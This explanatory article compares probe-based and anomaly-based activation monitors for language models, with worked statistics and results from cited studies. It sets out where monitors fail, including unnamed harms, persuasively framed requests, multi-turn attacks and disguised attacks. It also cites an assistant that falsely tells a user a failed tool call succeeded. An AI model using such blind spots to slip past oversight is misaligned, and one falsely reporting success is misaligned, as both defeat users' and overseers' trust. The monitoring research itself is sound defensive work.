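# Anomaly scoring versus sufficient-statistic monitors for model activations

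## What does an activation monitor have to decide?

An activation monitor is a program that calculates a score from the numbers a language model computes while processing a conversation, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Companies run monitors alongside their models because training a model to refuse harmful requests is not reliable enough. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give this reason for the monitors Google DeepMind added to Gemini in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

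Engineers can build an activation monitor in two ways. They can choose in advance which harms to detect and compress the activations to a summary that keeps the information about those harms. Or they can model what activations look like in ordinary use and flag whatever departs from that. The choice matters most for dangers nobody has thought of yet, because engineers can't choose those in advance.

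### Activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model holds a list of numbers for every token. That list is the token's activation at that layer. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds to the list it receives and does not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step roughly as follows:

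activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + perceptron output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the perceptron part transforms what has accumulated at the current token. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

The lists of activations are long. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, which makes 655,360 numbers for one token and about 655 million for a thousand-token conversation. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 61 layers and a hidden dimension of 7,168, so the order of magnitude is still similar.

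Each list is long partly because it has to carry everything the later layers need, including the word's meaning and grammatical role, the topic, the tone, and whatever the model has worked out so far about what comes next. Even thousands of numbers may be too few to give each of these its own place. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues describe as unproven for large models, a model stores many more features than it has numbers by making each feature a direction across the whole list, with the directions nearly at right angles to one another. Whatever the cause, individual numbers often respond to several unrelated concepts, so an engineer cannot expect to find one number that goes up when a user is planning a cyberattack. That information, if present, is probably spread over many numbers that also serve other purposes.

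Gao (2026) argues formally in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that, for a fixed model, the text determines the activations, so an ideal judge with the complete text would gain nothing from also seeing the activations. Activations are useful in practice because the model has already interpreted the text, and a small program can reuse the result with very little extra computation. By contrast, Kramár and colleagues note that checking every conversation with a second, comparably capable model could double the cost of running the service.

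### From activations to an alarm

An operator can only let a conversation continue, block it, or send it for closer review. The monitor therefore has to reduce millions of activation values to a choice among these actions, usually by computing a single score and comparing it with a threshold. In the Gemini work, the monitor computes the score from the activations of one layer near the middle of the model. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system runs a safeguard.

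The reduction happens across the numbers within each token and also across the tokens of the conversation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to combine scores across tokens, including the average over all tokens, the maximum, the last token's score, and the highest average within a sliding window. Suppose ten tokens in a conversation of 10,000 carry harmful content and score 5 each, while all the others score 0. The average is 0.005, which no threshold is likely to pick up, while the maximum is 5. But with the maximum, a single high-scoring harmless token can set off a false alarm, and this is more likely in a long conversation.

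A common way to set the threshold is to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate first. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) do this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, using 2,160 safe conversations of a familiar kind. At a 1% rate, about 21 of them score above the threshold. The procedure needs no dangerous examples, but the false-alarm rate holds only as long as live traffic resembles those conversations.

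It also needs enough harmless examples. According to Gao, an operator who wants 95% confidence that the true false alarm rate is at most 5% needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, even with the threshold set at the highest score among them. With fewer, there is too large a chance that the sample missed all the high-scoring harmless cases. The same formula requires 299 cases for a 1% limit.

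Kramár and colleagues instead choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, with the heaviest weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic. With either method, someone has to judge how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one danger, because the activations don't determine that number.

### Counting the errors

A small example fixes the vocabulary. Out of 10,000 conversations, 10 are dangerous, and a hypothetical monitor produces these counts:

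| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 108 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is dangerous, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that raise an alarm, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, here 100 of 9,990, or about 1%. Precision is the share of alarms raised by dangerous cases, here 8 of 108, or about 7%.

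The monitor in the table catches four in five dangerous conversations and flags only one in a hundred harmless ones, but more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. This is because the base rate is low. Harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so even 1% of them is far more than 80% of the dangerous ones. If 100 of the 10,000 conversations were dangerous, the same recall and FPR would give about 80 true alarms and 99 false ones, and precision would rise to 45%. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the point in computer security to Stefan Axelsson, who argued in 2000 that detecting intruders on a network requires a low false-positive rate as well as high recall. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, since the monitor in the table is right about 99% of the time and a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9%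 of the time.

All of these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold. Raising it lowers both recall and the FPR. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

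AUROC is useful for checking whether a score contains any signal, but it is a poor guide to how a monitor performs at a strict threshold. For example, two monitors could both have an AUROC of 0.95 on the traffic in the table. Monitor A scores nine of the ten dangerous conversations above every harmless one, and the tenth above only half of them. Monitor B scores each of the ten above exactly 95% of the harmless conversations. If the operator can tolerate an FPR of 1%, monitor A catches nine of the dangerous conversations and monitor B catches none, because 5% of the harmless conversations score higher than all ten dangerous ones. Gao makes the more general criticism that AUROC averages over many thresholds that no operator would use.

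An FPR means little unless one knows whether it refers to tokens, requests, conversations or whole tasks. The table counts conversations, but a monitor may have many occasions to raise an alarm while a language model carries out a single task with software tools. Gao calculates that if each harmless step has an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm, a harmless ten-step task has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of raising at least one.

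### Two ways to build the score

A sufficient-statistic monitor has to decide whether a conversation shows a harm that its designer named. In statistics, a sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about one specified unknown. Practical monitors only approximate this, typically with a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled activations. Kramár and colleagues targeted help with cyberattacks, while McKenzie and colleagues targeted "high-stakes" interactions, where the model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences. Guard models, which are language models trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, apply much the same approach to text. Ideally, only information about the named harm affects the score, so the monitor does not flag a harmless conversation for being strange. It may also miss dangers that its designer did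 not name.

An anomaly monitor instead has to decide whether a new activation resembles those recorded before. Its designer doesn't need examples of harm, only a trusted set of examples on which the model is assumed to behave normally and a description of the activations it produces on them. The anomaly score measures how badly a new activation fits that description, for instance by its Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the trusted average in units of the trusted data's own spread. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes detectors of this type, fitted to trusted data alone. A high score means that the activation is unusual, but not necessarily that anything is wrong.

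Network security has had the same division for decades. *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (2008) contrasts misuse detection, which matches traffic against known attacks, with anomaly detection, which compares it with a profile of normal behaviour. Misuse detection raised few false alarms but missed new attacks, while anomaly detection could find new attacks but raised many false alarms. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) draws the contrast in nearly the same terms. The same trade-off may apply to activation monitors, though perhaps not fully. An attack signature matches a fixed pattern, but a trained classifier can respond to cases that resemble its examples, so a monitor for named harms might also catch some similar harms that were not named.

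### Three kinds of dangerous state

How much the choice of design matters depends on what the developer knew beforehand. Some dangerous states are **named and common**. Requests for malware written in a familiar style are a plausible example. The developer can define the harm and collect many labelled cases, so there is little reason to ignore the labels and look for anomalies instead.

Other states are **named but rare**. A developer can describe a model that secretly sends a user's data to a third party, but may have few or no real instances to learn from. Rarity leaves little training data and also lowers the base rate, which reduces precision. Developers can have a language model write artificial examples, but these have their own quirks. McKenzie and colleagues did this for their high-stakes conversations, and their first attempts relied too heavily on particular words to signal high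 or low stakes. They had to filter the data so that a classifier could not succeed by spotting those words.

The remaining states are **unforeseen**, meaning nobody defined the harm before it occurred. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a guard model's training data labels every conversation with an outside function call "safe", and all of those calls succeed. After deployment a call fails, and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model has learned that conversations with function calls are safe, so it labels this one safe too. An anomaly detector can react to the error message, because it is unlike anything in the training data.

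Whether a failure is unforeseen depends on the developer and the date. Once someone reports a failure, developers can include it in the next monitor. This makes unforeseen failures awkward to study, since researchers can only collect failures that somebody has already noticed. Feng and colleagues deal with this by withholding known failures from the training data and treating them as new.

A danger the developer did not foresee may still produce familiar activations, meaning ones close to the trusted set. For example, an assistant that flatters a user into a bad decision may produce activations much like those of a polite assistant, and if the trusted set already contains such flattery, the monitor will treat it as normal. The reverse case is benign novelty, which is harmless material unlike anything in the trusted set, such as the harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili in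 Feng and colleagues' benchmark.

The case for anomaly scoring depends on two empirical questions: whether unfamiliar activations reveal unforeseen danger often enough to be useful, and how many false alarms result from looking for them, given that live traffic always contains some benign novelty. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a high false positive rate may be acceptable where an alarm only sends the conversation to a more careful check, but much less so where it interrupts the user. Feng and colleagues add that developers can add harmless anomalies to the training data so that the same ones don't keep raising alarms. Someone still has to examine each new kind of anomaly when it first appears.

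## How does a sufficient-statistic monitor work, and what does it discard?

A designer who doesn't want to flag everything unusual has to fix a target in advance. Call the target Y, and let it equal 1 if a conversation shows the named harm and 0 otherwise. The monitor replaces the activations X with a much smaller summary T(X) and decides from the summary alone. The summary is sufficient for Y when

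P(Y | X) = P(Y | T(X))

for every X. In other words, an observer with only the summary would give the harm the same probability as an observer with all the activations.

The same condition can be written in terms of mutual information, I(X;Y), which is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, states that T is sufficient exactly when I(T;Y) = I(X;Y).

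The full list of activations meets this condition because it leaves nothing out. A monitor needs something close to a minimal sufficient statistic, which is one that can be calculated from any other sufficient statistic. For a yes-or-no target, this is a single number, the probability P(Y=1 | X). So an ideal monitor could shrink 8,192 numbers to one and lose no information about Y. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule based on X has higher recall than a threshold on this number at the same false-positive rate. But nobody knows P(Y=1 | X) for a language model, so engineers have to assume a form for it or learn it from examples.

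### When a linear probe is exactly sufficient

There is one standard case in which the form is simple. Suppose harmful activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ₁ and harmless ones a Gaussian with mean μ₂, and both have the same covariance Σ, the matrix that records how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. Bayes' rule gives the log odds of harm for an activation x:

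log odds = log prior odds − ½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₁) + ½(x − μ₂)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₂)

Both brackets, when multiplied out, contain the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. This leaves

log odds = wᵀx + constant, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

The activation now enters only through wᵀx, so this one number is sufficient. A linear probe computes it by multiplying each activation value by a fixed weight and adding up the results.

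The factor Σ⁻¹ matters because activation values share noise. For example, if two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, and the harm raises the first by 1 on average but doesn't change the second, the formula gives weights of about 2.78 and −2.22. The second coordinate can't detect the harm by itself, but its negative weight subtracts noise that it shares with the first. The AUROC is 0.76 with the first coordinate alone and 0.88 with both.

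If real harmful and harmless activations have different covariances, the squared terms no longer cancel and a linear score loses information. Even if the covariances are equal, Σ for 8,192 activation values has about 33.6 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred labelled examples. Engineers therefore usually fit the weights directly to the labels with an algorithm such as logistic regression. With little data, the result may be nearly the same as ignoring the correlations. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) trained linear probes on 100 examples per class and found that the learned direction was almost identical to the difference between the two class averages.

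### The information bottleneck

Exact sufficiency is all or nothing, while an engineer may be content with a summary that keeps most of the information about Y at a fraction of the size. As Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun explain, Tishby and colleagues relaxed the definition in 1999 by allowing a summary to be partly random and to capture only some of I(X;Y). Their method, the information bottleneck, looks for the rule P(T | X) that minimises

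I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

I(X;T) is the number of bits the summary keeps about the activations, and the expression penalizes all of them, whether or not they are relevant to the target. I(T;Y) is the number of bits the summary keeps about the target. The designer sets β, the weight on I(T;Y). At β = 100, one more bit about the target justifies keeping up to 100 more bits about the activations. If β is 1 or less, no summary scores better than an empty one, which scores zero. This is because the summary gets all its information from X, so it can't hold more bits about Y than about X, and the expression can't fall below zero. As β grows large, the solution approaches a minimal sufficient statistic.

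Engineers who train probes rarely minimise this expression directly. Kramár and colleagues, for example, minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. The average penalty in bits is at least the uncertainty about Y that remains once T is known, so lowering the penalty raises a lower bound on I(T;Y). The compression comes from the form of the probe, which outputs one number however long the conversation is.

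### Harms outside the target

The bottleneck objective penalizes every bit the monitor keeps and rewards only bits about Y. The monitor may therefore discard any other information in the activations, including evidence of a different harm.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates with independent noise of variance 1, and both average 0 in harmless conversations. The named harm raises the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The sufficient score is then the first coordinate alone, and an alarm threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false-positive rate. The table shows the results for the named harm and three unnamed harms.

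| Conversation | Average of first coordinate | Average of second coordinate | Share raising an alarm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Named harm | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| Unnamed harm A | 0 | 5 | 1% |
| Unnamed harm B | 1 | 5 | 9% |
| Unnamed harm C | −1 | 5 | 0.04% |

Harm A stands out more clearly in the activations than the named harm does, and a threshold of 2.33 on the second coordinate would catch more than 99% of it. But the monitor flags harm A no more often than harmless conversations, and would do the same even if the shift were 500. No later stage that receives only the score can tell the two apart, because they produce the same distribution of scores. Harm B partly resembles the named harm, so the monitor detects some of it without being designed to. Harm C shifts the first coordinate in the opposite direction from the named harm, so it raises fewer alarms than harmless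 traffic.

McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this blind spot.

### Rare harms inside the target

Naming a harm doesn't guarantee that the summary keeps it, because the objective is an average over all traffic. A summary can never hold more information about Y than there is uncertainty about Y to begin with. For a yes-or-no state with probability p, that uncertainty is

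H(Y) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When p is one in a million, H(Y) is about 0.00002 bits. A property present in half of all conversations can carry one bit, roughly 47,000 times as much.

The small number of bits matters when the rare harm competes with something common for a place in the same summary. If the rare harm is the only target, the number doesn't matter, because a flag for it would take equally few bits. A harm found in 1% of conversations carries up to 0.08 bits. If one score is trained on both harms, capturing 0.03% more information about the common one would improve the training objective as much as going from no information about the rare one to perfect detection. Chance differences between training runs could easily be larger than that. A random sample of a million conversations also has a 37% chance of containing no example of the rare harm.

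### Reweighting the objective

Designers can give some conversations more weight than others. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained probes at Anthropic to detect attempts to get information about biological weapons. They assume that such attempts are a negligible share of real traffic, but half of their roughly 70,000 training prompts were such attempts. With that even split, knowing whether a prompt is harmful provides one full bit of information.

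In the ideal case, rebalancing the training data doesn't change how the probe ranks inputs. The log odds are the sum of a base-rate term and a term for the evidence in the activations, and rebalancing changes only the first, so every score shifts by the same amount. But the outputs are no longer accurate probabilities for real traffic. If a probe trained on balanced data gives a 99% chance of harm and the true base rate is one in a million, the actual chance is about one in 10,000.

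Designers can also weight the objective by how much each type of error matters. Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold using a weighted sum of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Because the sum uses rates instead of counts, the rarity of attacks no longer reduces their contribution.

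Both methods need examples of the harm. A weight multiplies the examples a developer has, and for an unforeseen harm there aren't any.

### Keeping many targets at once

Another answer is to make Y broader. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) replaced whole categories of misuse with a library of 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, posing as a human, telling the user to click something, or discussing taxation. For each element, they generated short example texts, asked the monitored model to revise them while thinking about the element, and recorded its activations. They then trained one small network to estimate which elements are present as the model generates text.

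Separate rules define misuse as combinations of elements. A conversation that contains both a threat and the topic of taxation matches the rule for a tax-authority scam. The phishing rule requires the model to be creating content and either telling someone to click or provide something or dealing with personal information. If a new harm combines elements already in the library, a developer can cover it by writing a rule, without training anything.

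Rozenfeld and colleagues tested rules for nine kinds of misuse on the language model Mistral-7B. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for each kind, and the false-positive rate on harmless conversations about closely related topics averaged below 1%. A classifier trained directly on the nine categories had a false-positive rate of 7% on average and 35% for phishing. The rules did less well on ordinary chat, where they flagged 8.8% of harmless conversations from one public dataset and 0.8% from another. This may be partly because some rules are broad. For example, a request to write a newsletter with a sign-up link seems to satisfy the phishing rule. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the misuse conversations in the main test, so the detector may have succeeded partly by recognizing GPT-4.1's style.

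The GAVEL library reduces the blind spot but doesn't remove it. None of its 23 elements corresponds to a failed function call or a false report of success, so it would not detect the assistant that hides a failed call from its user. Even with those elements, the monitor would raise no alarm unless someone had also written the rule.

A general feature dictionary goes further by not starting from named concepts. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its target is in effect the activation itself, so it may preserve signs of harms that no one had in mind. But its training objective is usually also an average, here of reconstruction error, so a feature that appears once in a million conversations contributes very little. Rozenfeld and colleagues object that such dictionaries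 are expensive to train and aren't guaranteed to contain the concepts that matter for safety. McKenzie and colleagues avoided them because earlier studies had found them unreliable for monitoring. Even with a perfect dictionary, somebody would have to decide which entries should raise an alarm. Only a summary from which the activations can be fully recovered is certain to preserve every possible target, and such a summary doesn't compress them.

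### Why read activations instead of text?

The same theory shows why, as Gao argues, activations can't tell an ideal reader of the full text anything more. Let S be the complete text that a fixed model receives, including any hidden instructions and tool outputs. The information that S and X together hold about Y can be split up in two ways:

I(S,X;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(X;Y | S) = I(X;Y) + I(S;Y | X)

Once S is known, X is known too, because the model computes it from S. So X adds nothing and I(X;Y | S) is zero. Rearranging gives

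I(X;Y) = I(S;Y) − I(S;Y | X) ≤ I(S;Y)

because mutual information is never negative. This is the data-processing inequality. It means that the activations hold at most as much information about the harm as the text does, and exactly as much only if they are sufficient for Y. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) concludes that, under a mild assumption, a language model's representations of a sentence hold the same information about its grammar as the sentence itself. On that view, research on probes needs a definition of how easy information is to extract, and the amount present is beside the point.

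*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines usable information as how much X helps to predict Y when the predictor has to come from a restricted family, such as all linear classifiers. Under this definition, computation can create usable information. For example, an encrypted message already determines the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it until someone decrypts it.

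For a smaller example that applies this to probes, let a and b be two fair coin flips coded as 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Y is determined by a and b, but a linear probe that reads only those two values can do no better than guess. If an earlier computation also supplies the product ab, then a linear probe can read Y perfectly, because Y = a + b − 2ab, even though the product adds no information beyond a and b. A language model's layers may do something similar for harmfulness on a much larger scale. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point when it observes that learning from a model's embeddings is easier than learning from short word sequences.

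*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2026) tests how much a monitor gains from reading the particular computation that produced a behaviour. The monitors predicted whether a model had changed its answer because of a hint from the user. One monitor read the activations from the original conversation. Others read the same model's activations on altered versions of the conversation, which were paraphrased, packed into a single message, or given an added system prompt. Across four models, monitors using the original activations reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and those using the single-message version reached 0.95 to 0.97. Across this task and a second one involving prompt injections, the original activations' advantage over the best alternative never exceeded 0.014, though it was often larger on examples where paraphrasing changed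 the correct label. At least on these tasks, most of the benefit seems to come from having a capable model process the conversation, and only a little from reading the original computation.

The inequality does not apply when something other than the visible text affects the activations. Oldfield and colleagues showed this by adding a fixed random vector, with a randomly chosen sign, to one model's activations. The text contained no information about the sign, but a monitor reading the activations could learn to identify it.

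### Performance on familiar and unfamiliar traffic

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, using artificial conversations and activations from layer 31 of the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B. They tested the probes on six outside datasets that included medical notes and tool use. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as for medium-sized language models used as monitors, and the probes needed roughly a millionth of the extra computation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language-model monitor. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting in question improved the probes considerably.

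The probes' errors suggest that they had learned something close to the named target but not identical to it. A user's message about picking up a food order through the emergency exit triggered a false positive, and removing the word "emergency" eliminated it. Humour sometimes lowered the score of a dangerous request, as did placing it after a harmless request about a trip to Barcelona.

Kramár and colleagues trained probes for Gemini on short prompts and tested them on several kinds of traffic that differed from the training data. The table compares three monitors: a linear probe averaged over all tokens, the probe the researchers selected for further work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to detect attacks.

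| Test | Averaged linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed: attacks disguised by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms: short ordinary traffic | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

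The averaged probe failed on long prompts because a short request hardly moves an average over 900,000 tokens. The selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest one. Another variant went further and added up the highest token scores from 20 separate scorers. It caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

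Cunningham and colleagues had the same trouble with averaging. Their averaged probe did worse than the smallest dedicated classifier they tested, while a probe that took the maximum of a moving average did about as well as a classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. But McKenzie and colleagues found averaging to be among the best methods, probably because they were detecting the stakes of a conversation, which depend on all of it. The rule for combining tokens is part of the summary, and whether it discards anything important depends on what the monitor is meant to detect.

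Mishra and colleagues ran a harder test with 38 activation readers (probes and similar simple classifiers) on 15 open models. Some readers used the activation at the last token of the user's instruction, when the model has just processed the whole request, and others used the activation at the last token before the reply. On prompts like the training data, almost every monitor was close to perfect, and the activation readers had AUROCs of at least 0.998. The researchers then collected 2,248 prompts with misleading wording, such as harmful requests with a respectable justification and harmless requests with a violent word added.

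Performance dropped sharply at the end of the instruction. Latent Guard, which compares an activation with the average harmful and harmless ones, had a median AUROC of 0.62, while a classifier that only counts words and word pairs reached 0.75. Linear probes trained on 2,000 examples per class reached 0.81, but a text classifier using sentence embeddings from a separate small model scored 0.79 with the same examples. The probes had a clear advantage on requests with persuasive framing, where their AUROC was 0.11 higher. Overall, though, these methods detected little from the activations that a lightweight text classifier couldn't detect from the prompt.

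The readers placed just before the reply looked more promising. For each model, the researchers set the threshold so that a reader flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, about one in twenty. Latent Guard at this position caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models' own refusals caught 32%. (These are medians for separate quantities. Model by model, the median gain was 7.4 percentage points.)

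This gain seems to come from reading the model's decision to refuse. Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models and looked only at prompts that one refused and the other answered. If a reader's score depended only on the request, it would rank these prompts the same way whichever model it was attached to. The readers at the end of the instruction nearly did this, but before the reply each reader's score tended to follow its own model's choice. Training on more examples labelled for harm also made the linear probe at this position worse, though it should help a reader that detects harm. With 100 examples per class the probe beat the refusals by about 8 percentage points, but with 2,000 it fell below them.

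Part of the gain is also an artefact of how the study counted refusals. It searched for stock phrases, so it missed refusals worded differently. Of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. But some of the replies the reader flagged were full compliance, so part of the gain is real. The study also didn't test probes that combine many tokens, like the ones for Gemini, so those might do better.

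The readers were fitted to the wrong Y. Latent Guard's original training set consists of harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. Harm and refusal are the same label within that set, so a summary that is sufficient for one is sufficient for the other. The two labels differ when a disguised harmful request gets the model to answer, which is when an operator most needs the monitor. In one example, a user asked about faking invoices and presented the request as fraud prevention. Gemma-3-12B explained the techniques, and the prompt was not flagged by Latent Guard at either position, a linear probe, or the guard model Llama Guard 3. In each of the three models studied most closely, between 366 and 568 of the 750 harmful prompts with persuasive framing got an answer and passed both Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3.

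## How is an anomaly score computed from activations?

An anomaly monitor uses only a description of the activations on the trusted set, with no target Y. That description is often a single multivariate Gaussian, in which case the anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance.

### The Mahalanobis distance, step by step

The designer first chooses which of a conversation's activations to score. Feng and colleagues use the last token at the final layer. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last token can reflect the whole conversation. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which describes a safety filter for software built on language models, instead averages all tokens at the second-to-last layer. Both methods turn each conversation into one list x of d numbers.

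The designer then runs the model on n trusted conversations and calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the recorded lists:

μ = average of xᵢ

Σ = average of (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The score of a new activation x is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

For a Gaussian, the log density at x is −½D² plus a constant, so a high score means a low density. In the linear probe's log odds, the squared terms from the two Gaussians cancel. The anomaly score uses only one Gaussian, so the squared term remains and a deviation from the mean in any direction raises the score, whether or not it is related to harm.

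For example, if two activation values each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, Σ⁻¹ has 2.78 on the diagonal and −2.22 off the diagonal.

| Activation | Ordinary distance from the mean | D² | Share of trusted activations with a higher D² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A = (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4.4 | 11% |
| B = (1, −1) | 1.41 | 10.0 | 0.7% |
| C = (5, 5) | 7.07 | 27.8 | 0.0001% |

B is more anomalous than A, even though it is half as far from the mean. Each of B's values is ordinary on its own, at one standard deviation from average, but the two have opposite signs, which is unusual because they tend to rise and fall together in trusted conversations. A threshold of 9.21, which flags 1% of trusted activations, raises an alarm for B but not for A.

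Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, use an equivalent formula that makes the reason easier to see. Principal component analysis rotates the axes so that the trusted data are uncorrelated along them. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the deviations along the new axes and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the trusted variances, then

D² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d

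In the example, the variance is 1.8 along the diagonal where the two values agree and 0.2 along the diagonal where they differ. A deviates by 2.83 along the first diagonal, so its squared deviation divided by the variance is 8/1.8 = 4.4. B deviates by 1.41 along the second, which gives 2/0.2 = 10. A deviation of the same size counts nine times as much along the second diagonal because trusted activations vary less there.

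### When the trusted set is small

The formula uses the inverse of Σ, which doesn't exist when there are too few examples. A set of n conversations can vary in at most n − 1 directions around its mean. With 1,000 conversations and 4,096 activation values, at least 3,097 directions have an estimated variance of zero, and the formula divides by that variance.

A common remedy is to add a small constant to every diagonal entry of Σ. *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer* (2024) adds 0.0001. With that constant, a deviation of 1 along a direction in which the trusted set doesn't vary contributes 10,000 to D², so such directions can dominate the score. Larger constants weaken this effect, and a very large one makes D² approximately a multiple of the squared Euclidean distance.

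Another option is to keep only the directions in which the trusted data vary, as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* does for one of its scores. This avoids dividing by zero, but the monitor then can't detect changes in any other direction, which may be where something new would appear.

Even when Σ has an inverse, the designer has to set the threshold using trusted conversations left out of the fit. Suppose there are 5,000 activation values and 10,000 trusted conversations, all exactly Gaussian. The average D² of the fitted conversations is 5,000, but new conversations of the same kind average about 10,000, because the estimate of Σ partly reflects chance patterns in the fitted conversations. A threshold that flags 1% of the fitted conversations would therefore flag nearly every new one.

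### From image classifiers to assistants

The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published the distance in 1936. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to the internal features of image classifiers. They calculated a mean for each class of image and one covariance shared by all classes, then scored a new image by its distance from the nearest class mean. They reasoned that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give class probabilities of the same form as a classifier's usual output layer, so features trained for that layer might be roughly Gaussian.

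One of their tests used pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as input to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. With a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the distance at the final layer rejected 55% of the house numbers, and a weighted sum of distances from several layers rejected 91%.

Podolskiy and colleagues did the same for text, detecting requests that a dialogue system didn't support. On a dataset with 150 supported kinds of request, the distance reached an AUROC of 0.984 with activations from the language model RoBERTa, compared with 0.971 for a score based on the classifier's own confidence. Ordinary distance did much worse. The remaining errors often involved requests close in meaning to a supported one. For example, the system could send text messages, and the detector accepted a request to read a friend's messages.

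Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the idea to detecting strange or harmful requests to an assistant. They fitted the mean and covariance to activations on prompts from their helpfulness data, then measured how far unseen helpfulness prompts and harmful prompts lay from that fit. They used no harmful prompts in the fitting so that the detector wouldn't depend on the particular harmful content they happened to have. Larger models gave better detection, and in the large models the middle layers did best. The highest AUROC, from a model with 52 billion parameters, was about 0.85, which they acknowledge is clearly lower than a method aimed specifically at harmful prompts would achieve.

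### Other scores and their assumptions

Bai and colleagues used a variant of the relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. Ren and colleagues fit one Gaussian to each class and a background Gaussian to all the classes together, then subtract the background distance from the class distance to get a likelihood ratio. This score is meant for subtle anomalies, where much of the ordinary distance may come from variation unrelated to class. It assumes that such variation affects both distances about equally.

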